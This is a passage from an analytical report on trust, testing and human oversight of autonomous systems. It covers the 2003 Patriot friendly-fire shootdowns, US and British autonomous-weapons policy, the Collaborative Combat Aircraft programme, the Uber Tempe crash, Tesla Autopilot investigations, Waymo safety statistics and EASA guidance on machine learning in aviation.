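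Chiou and Lee argued in 2023 that designers should stress responsiveness over calibration. In their view, having a machine that responds to the operator's goals and situation matters more than having an operator who accurately judges a machine whose behavior is fixed. A responsive supply vehicle might slow down in rain, ask for help earlier when its operator is busy, and change its route when a commander says that keeping the ambulance route clear matters more than arriving on time.

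Responsiveness is a good aim for a vehicle that shares a changing task with people, but its operators still need calibrated trust. They have to know when the vehicle will respond correctly and when it will misunderstand them. Responsiveness may make this harder to learn, because a vehicle that adapts to each operator could have a different failure rate with each one. The test team would then need to measure its reliability with a range of operators, including busy ones who give unclear instructions.

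## Military aircraft, air defence and autonomous weapons

The supply vehicle's operator can usually stop it and look again, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether a radar track is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, and waiting could get them killed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot, an American system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three men on board.

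### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software compares each object's flight path with stored criteria, and it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. They got no reply and fired in self-defence.

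A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. The crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

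On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit had been keeping its launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired although nobody had ordered it to.

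In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

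Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The risk was higher for aircraft that came near a Patriot, since many of the sorties never did. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need roughly 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000, so no peacetime test campaign could have established the rate by counting shootdowns.

Testers apparently found the fault before the war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, reported that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. The Army had neither fixed the problem satisfactorily nor built it into the crews' training, so the operators' trust in the system did not reflect the test evidence.

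Hawley concluded that crews had placed unwarranted trust in the automation. He blamed the Army more than the crews, because it had given them a monitoring job without working out what the job required. Training consisted largely of drills, which taught operators to follow procedures quickly but not to question what the screen showed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, the same problem Tate saw in self-driving cars. Requiring a human to supervise the weapon doesn't solve this, since humans were supervising both Patriot units.

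### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, hours and types of target. Because the directive doesn't define "appropriate", the requirement can cover very different weapons, but testers have no set standard for deciding whether a weapon meets it.

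Other requirements are easier to test. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. Its display must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a display might have shown the second Patriot unit that readying the launchers would also fire them.

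An autonomous weapon also needs two rounds of senior approval unless it is exempt. Before formal development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from what the officials approved.

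One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. These weapons must still meet the testing requirements. Patriot, which produced the best-documented failures of an autonomous weapon, would probably qualify. The exemption is sensible because a base under missile attack needs such defences and militaries have used them for decades, although that long use did not prevent Patriot's errors in 2003.

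Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

### Changes since 2023

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to issue it within 90 days and to review the policy every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the policy requires.

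The memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more ambitious than testing a system only within its operational design domain. It also aims to speed up adoption, which could conflict with these goals.

Some analysts want the update to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets could fall outside it even if its users accept nearly every recommendation. This gap matters because people readily approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

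NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. A move to human monitoring could matter a great deal, since Patriot crews failed at that task.

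The Pentagon has also shortened the approval process for defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials may grant temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay. These temporary approvals resemble the limited licences that Tate and colleagues proposed, provided that somebody withdraws them when later evidence is bad.

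KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The ten projects are a small sample from more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

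The directive relies on a wider plan to put those principles into practice. The watchdog found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, and the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A requirement to monitor weapons in service has little effect without enough staff to carry it out.

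### The lethal-weapons guidebook and British policy

In April 2025 the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, for which an Army laboratory surveyed soldiers, issued a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers the weapons' reliability and operators' trust in them. The guidebook is guidance and does not replace the approvals under the directive.

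A team testing a system like Patriot would need to measure both its reliability and its operators' trust in it. To measure reliability, the testers could fly friendly aircraft with their transponders switched off and count the misclassifications. To measure trust, they could show crews a mix of true and false missile tracks and record which ones the crews fired at.

Britain took a broader approach in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It sets out how defence organisations should apply five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

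| | US Directive 3000.09 | British JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | AI throughout defence, including in weapons |
| **Senior scrutiny** | Named officials approve certain weapons twice | Defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and scrutiny rises with risk |
| **Human role in using force** | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A separate 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" |

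The American directive clearly covers weapons that run on hand-written rules, whereas under the British policy, JSP 936, someone must first decide whether such software counts as AI. But JSP 936 also applies to planning and intelligence tools that can shape an attack without being weapons, and CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap in its own policy. Both governments let the amount of human involvement depend on context, but Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement.

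### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

The US Air Force is applying many of these ideas in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury, and General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

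In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight, according to an Air Force announcement reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The pilot gave high-level instructions, including some for simulated combat tasks, and software on the YFQ-44A determined how to carry them out. The Experimental Operations Unit, which is giving operators access to the aircraft, took part with test and software units.

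The Air Force's account is good evidence that the two aircraft can work together in this way, but weak evidence of reliability, because the public accounts don't state how many instructions, failures or interventions there were. The officials who described the flight as a success also run the programme. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists many things still to be tested, including electronic interference, broken communications and permission to use weapons.

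Earlier demonstrations support narrower claims. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet standing in for the new ones. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reports that General Atomics worked on the demonstration with Lockheed Martin and L3Harris. A Lockheed Martin manager praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces", but a manufacturer's opinion of its own display cannot replace tests of the decisions pilots make with it. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire test against a simulated target at Edwards Air Force Base, which provides little evidence of how it would perform against an enemy trying to survive.

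Contractors sometimes describe building trust as only a matter of persuasion. At a conference in September 2026, the chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, said that operators could rely on his directed-energy weapons to destroy drones cheaply and with little collateral damage. He said the challenge was building that trust: "It's not science fiction. It's physics fact." *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports no test results with the claim. Even if the physics is sound, operators also need to know how often the whole system works in rain, among friendly drones or against a large swarm.

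Exercises should provide better evidence than demonstrations. Airmen from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada have flown the YFQ-44A in an exercise on operating from dispersed locations. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* says the aircraft will also take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told a meeting in July that operators have to build a basis for trust over time, through simulation and experience in the field (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The Air Force's exercises, like the supply vehicle's training, should include failures.

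Time may be short, because the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's mission includes rapidly building uncrewed forces.

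### When surprising behaviour is correct

In War on the Rocks, a test pilot who supervised a CCA's software in flight proposes that the Air Force write an "agent manual" to teach operators to judge unexpected behaviour on its merits. Test pilots normally treat such behaviour as a malfunction. The pilot argues that an autonomous agent might find a good solution nobody anticipated, and that an operator who overrides every surprise will lose that advantage.

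The manual would cover supervising agents on any aircraft that uses the same control software. It would classify tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which may differ from their difficulty for a person. For example, if one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot makes a small change to the route, but the agent may never have seen the new shape in training and might cut across the corner to cover more ground. The manual would also express risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

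The pilot's own flight shows why this is hard. When the software first controlled one of these aircraft in the air, its task was to hold a given height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. The unexpected turn was a mistake, and an expert was on call to help judge it. A fighter pilot in combat would have no expert to call and little time to decide.

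Whether an operator should override an agent's surprising actions by default depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an agent surprises its operator on 50 of 1,000 patrols, and 45 of the surprises are improvements while five would end in a collision. If the operator can't tell them apart, overriding all 50 gives up 45 improvements to prevent five collisions. Overriding is an easy choice in a peacetime test, but a harder one in a battle where some of the 45 improvements would have saved the fighter pilot's life.

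Runtime assurance could allow some unexpected manoeuvres without requiring the operator to judge each one. A verified monitor could keep the aircraft a minimum distance from others and inside the permitted area, and keep its weapons locked. Within those limits, the agent could turn in a way that no pilot would, as one did on the X-62A. The operator would still have to watch for poor tactics, but a bad guess would be less likely to cause a collision. The test team could replay each unexpected manoeuvre and add it to the manual as an example of good or bad behaviour.

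The War on the Rocks essay argues that Directive 3000.09 is the wrong place for such detail, since it sets policy for all weapons. That seems right, but one of the directive's tests is that a weapon should "function as anticipated", so a programme that welcomes surprising behaviour will have to specify which kinds it anticipates. Limits on the result, such as staying inside an area, are easier to state in advance than a list of permitted manoeuvres.

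### Why war weakens the evidence

**Adaptive enemies.** An enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly, so a weapon may fail more often in combat than in testing. Suppose a decoy always fools a weapon and appears in 1% of its tests, giving a failure rate from decoys of 1%. If the enemy learns this and uses the decoy in half of all attacks, the rate rises to 50%, although the weapon hasn't changed. An enemy may also want the weapon to hit the wrong target. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

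**Lost communications.** The directive calls for weapons that stop or ask for help when they can't complete an attack as intended, but a weapon can't ask for help while its communications are jammed. Conventional uncrewed aircraft then follow a fixed routine that operators know in advance, whereas an agent may choose its own response. Many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to control the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. If a child walks up to the target in that time and the link is down, the operator can't call off the attack. Even without jamming, an F-22 pilot may have to limit radio transmissions to keep the aircraft hard to detect.

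Live data on air defence systems are scarce. Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 appear to have succeeded, but nine successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 28%, and they all came from one war against one enemy. Combat records are also harder to check than test records, because wreckage may lie in enemy territory and nobody may know what the weapon failed to detect.

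Usage is an even weaker sign of trust in the military than in civilian life, because personnel can be ordered to work with a system they distrust. A driver who distrusts a car's autopilot can leave it off, but a pilot may have to fly beside an uncrewed jet, and infantry may have to advance under its protection, whatever they think of it. Commanders need a way to hear doubts before an operation, because soldiers who can't refuse a system may be the first to notice that it has stopped working properly.

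An air defence crew may have too little time to use a veto well. Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km away, travelling at 1,000 metres per second. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If the interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach it at a safe distance, the crew has at most eight seconds to notice the track, check it and act. A person can press a button in that time but can hardly investigate whether the software is wrong. Giving the crew a veto might therefore satisfy a rule about human control without preventing many mistakes. It would be more useful for commanders to decide beforehand when to allow automatic fire, and to switch it off when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and the missile threat is low, which was roughly the situation in Iraq in April 2003.

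### Objections that testing cannot answer

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Many critics think a weapon could meet this standard and still be unacceptable.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they violate human dignity. A person who decides to kill can recognise that the target is a human being and can choose mercy, while software only matches data to a description. On this view, better accuracy doesn't help, because the wrong lies in leaving the decision to a machine. Defenders reply that a cruise missile doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either, and that victims have more reason to care whether they survive than whether a person made the decision. The roboticist Ronald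 Arkin argued in 2010 that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire even if that means being destroyed. Tests could support or refute his claim but not the dignity objection, so the two sides can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether using the weapon is acceptable.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. Its programmers may have worked carefully, its commander may have had no way to foresee the act, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with care and within the law. An assurance case makes it easier to hold them responsible, because it records who accepted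 which risk and on what evidence. A commander who used a weapon in untested conditions, for example, would have little excuse. But this approach works least well for behaviour that was truly unforeseeable, and an air force that teaches operators to expect surprises will encounter more such behaviour.

Some legal judgements are also hard to test. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Testers can measure how often a weapon distinguishes a tank from a bus, but they have no agreed scale for comparing the military value of destroying a bridge with the lives of the people near it. Supporters of autonomous weapons respond that commanders can make this judgement before launch and confine the weapon to places with few civilians, such as the open sea. This is a good argument for narrow uses, but it gets weaker the longer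 a weapon operates and the more its surroundings can change.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that individuals and criminals could buy or build autonomous weapons. A reliable weapon would be more dangerous in their hands than an unreliable one. The White House memorandum makes the opposite argument about rivals, saying they already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. An American decision to hold back might not stop them, but American testing standards might not either.

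Governments have not settled the dispute. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick, legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and any decision required everyone's agreement. The delegates gave themselves two more years to work on rules that may be voluntary. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. It wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives.

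That proposal would allow defences against missiles, which many critics find easier to accept. It would still depend on evidence from testing, because a weapon can comply with a rule against targeting people only if it classifies its targets correctly. Patriot helped to destroy two crewed aircraft that its software had classified as missiles.

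## Automated driving and civil aviation

The Patriot crews were trained soldiers working under orders. Someone who buys a car with automated steering may have no training in it, and a passenger in a driverless taxi has nothing to operate. Cars therefore raise two trust problems. In supervised driving, a person has to stay alert while using a system that seldom fails. In driverless service, nobody in the car is watching the road, so regulators, passengers and everyone else on the street have to decide whether to trust the system.

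### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator behind the wheel.

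| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It kept changing its label for her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 seconds | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, at 40 mph |
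| 0.2 seconds | It alerted the operator |

Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The later times come from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article. At 40 mph a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs less than 30 metres to stop, so the sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The tracking software failed, much as the supply vehicle's did when it deleted a person who had walked behind a lorry. *Blind Spot* adds that Uber's developers had switched off the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, which left only the operator to brake in an emergency.

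The operator of the Uber test car was looking down before the crash, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment, oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber's automated driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

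The operator's phone use and the company's decisions both matter, but the company's decisions are easier to generalise from. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late for anyone to act on. Uber had given one person a monitoring job that people do badly, and had removed both the colleague and the automatic brake that might have compensated for her lapses.

Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is a good regression test, but the developers already knew the scene, so the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from any company testing such systems. NHTSA (2020) quoted this request in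 its reply. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, but these reports provide evidence only after something has gone wrong.

### Autopilot and driver engagement

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. If such a system failed once every 500 hours and the driver had to take over, someone who used it for an hour every working day would face a failure about once every two years. That driver would get very little practice at taking over and would be strongly tempted to stop watching the road.

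In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency had found a "critical safety gap" because Tesla's measures to keep drivers attentive did not work well enough. According to F&I and Showroom, foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. This is overtrust on a large scale, but the count doesn't show how often such crashes happen because it doesn't include the miles people drove safely.

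Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and the remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether drivers now pay attention.

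NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. By then at least 20 updated cars had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without mileage data. NHTSA's own test is more worrying because, with the camera obscured, the agency could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026.

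A separate investigation concerns Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. MITRE's warning about fog and sensors seems to apply, since a driver can see glare or fog but can't see that it has impaired the cameras.

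### How Waymo removes the driver

Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless-taxi service, usually follows the same steps before opening a service to everyone, according to its 2026 announcements. First, a specialist sits in each new type of vehicle while the software drives. The cars then run without a specialist but carry only employees, as Waymo said it would do in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Next, Waymo admits members of the public from a waiting list, and later it opens the app to everyone. In Houston, the waiting-list stage began in February and carried more than 100,000 riders before the service opened to everyone in August. Waymo tests freeway driving separately.

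The sequence resembles the supply vehicle's graduated licences, but the army's authority is separate from the team that builds the vehicle, whereas Waymo decides when a software release is ready using its own safety case. Some states add their own checks, such as California's permits.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it published. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

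| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large for chance to plausibly explain. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169.

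Other drivers probably cause many of those 88. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one ran into them, compared with 100 for human drivers. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern, but Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary when struck.

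The data can't yet support a separate claim about deaths. Waymo said in an earlier edition of the same comparison that it had driven too few miles to make one. The fleet has nearly reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and one fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million.

### Disputes over the comparison

Most of the remaining uncertainty lies in the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%, and the number of crashes avoided falls from 841 to roughly 510. The reduction is still large, but this one assumption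 changes the estimate by more than the full width of its statistical interval. Waymo's claim that the data are "unequivocal" is therefore too strong for the exact figure.

The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers in old cars. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether the taxis make its streets safer, but it doesn't show that the taxis drive better than a sober, attentive person. Insurance claims allow a separate comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

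Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates, because a taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%.

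The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) restricted federal crash reports to crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The study covers nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, less than a fifth of Waymo's current total, and was still a preprint in July 2026. The analysts were independent, but the crash reports came from Waymo, whose website also lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners.

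The results varied more by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can be compatible because they count different crashes over different periods. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

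IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal reports need improvement. Jang found that companies record driverless operation differently, so selecting reports marked as having no operator yields 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of crash severity, because fleets tow cars that can't resume driving, even after minor damage. More broadly, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that regulators designed such reports to monitor incidents, so they can't be used to rank companies without further assumptions.

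Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. CBT News mentions a string of recent Waymo recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Crash counts leave out such violations when no one is hit, but regulators should not wait for a collision before acting. Waymo's record also does not transfer to its competitors. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, paused operations nationwide in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, techyes (2023) reported.

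### The UN rules on automated driving

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect. European countries, Japan and many others approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, based on UN regulations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane and hand control back on request. It first applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Regulation 171 took effect in 2024 and covers systems that the driver must supervise, including how the car checks that the driver is engaged.

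Neither provides a general route to approval for a driverless taxi. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation that would provide one, and sent it for a vote due in June. Manufacturers would need an audited safety-management system, a safety case and a way to monitor their cars in service, much as UL 4600 recommends. UN regulations usually take effect several months after adoption, so even if the vote is favourable, the older two would still apply in late 2026.

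### European guidance on machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sets out four levels based on how work is divided between the person and the machine. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorting maintenance records |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggesting a diversion airport to a pilot |
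| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Flying an approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing after the pilot has passed out |

The amount of evidence required rises with the risk and with how far people rely on the output. A tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. EASA adds that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It also asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test that Uber's arrangement in Tempe would have failed.

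*Learning assurance* addresses a gap in the usual way of certifying software. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement, but they can't do this with the millions of numbers in a neural network. Instead, they base the assurance argument on the data and the training process, in steps much like those of AMLAS. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the operational domain might be paved runways in daylight with at least 5 km visibility. Engineers would have to show that the network does about as well on new images as on its training images, and that glare or a dirty lens doesn't disrupt its performance. They would then use the measured error rate in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

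That last step is the hardest because, for large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose the network misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, and an independent check against satellite navigation misses one in 10,000 of those errors. An error would then go undetected once in 100 million approaches. At one approach per flight hour, that is ten times the allowed rate, even if the network and the check never fail for the same reason.

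*Operational explainability* concerns the information a pilot or controller needs while using the system, which differs from what an engineer needs to debug it. A pilot on approach might need an outline around the runway the network has detected and a clear signal when the network no longer detects it.

Most of this remains guidance. EASA published detailed advice on levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and a proposed third edition in June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 account lists these documents and its research projects but no machine-learning system it has approved for flight. Garmin's Autoland received its first certificate in 2020, before any of these documents.

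### Comparing the sectors

| | Supervised cars | Driverless taxis | Civil aircraft | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure budget** | No general numerical limit in US law | No general numerical limit in US law; companies compare themselves with human drivers | About one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for large aircraft | Depends on the mission and the threat |
| **Operating data** | Millions of cars, but the manufacturer holds most of the records | About 51 million Waymo miles in three months | Plentiful for routine flight, scarce for emergencies | A handful of real engagements |
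| **Operator training** | An ordinary driving licence | Company training for remote staff, none for passengers | Training for the aircraft type and regular checks | Military training, often in drills |
| **Who can halt operations** | The driver, for one car; NHTSA can seek a recall | The company, for the whole fleet; regulators in some states | The pilot, for one flight; regulators can ground a type | Commanders |

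The gap between the road and aviation figures is smaller than it looks. At 30 mph, the American road death rate is roughly one death per three million hours, about 300 times the aviation limit. But the road rate covers every cause of death, including drunk driving, while the aviation limit applies to one kind of equipment failure at a time.

Aviation's practices for people who monitor machines should also work for test drivers and remote staff. They can practise handling failures in a simulator, take regular checks and work in pairs, as Uber's crews did until a few months before the Tempe crash. These practices won't work for two million Tesla owners, because nobody can call them in for simulator training. Their cars have to limit where the system works and detect when the driver looks away. A verified backup that acts when the person does not, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance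 System does in aircraft, could further protect both groups.

Aircraft makers could record scenes, replay them through each new software version and release each version in stages, as road fleet operators do. This works even with little traffic, because one recorded failure is enough to create a test.

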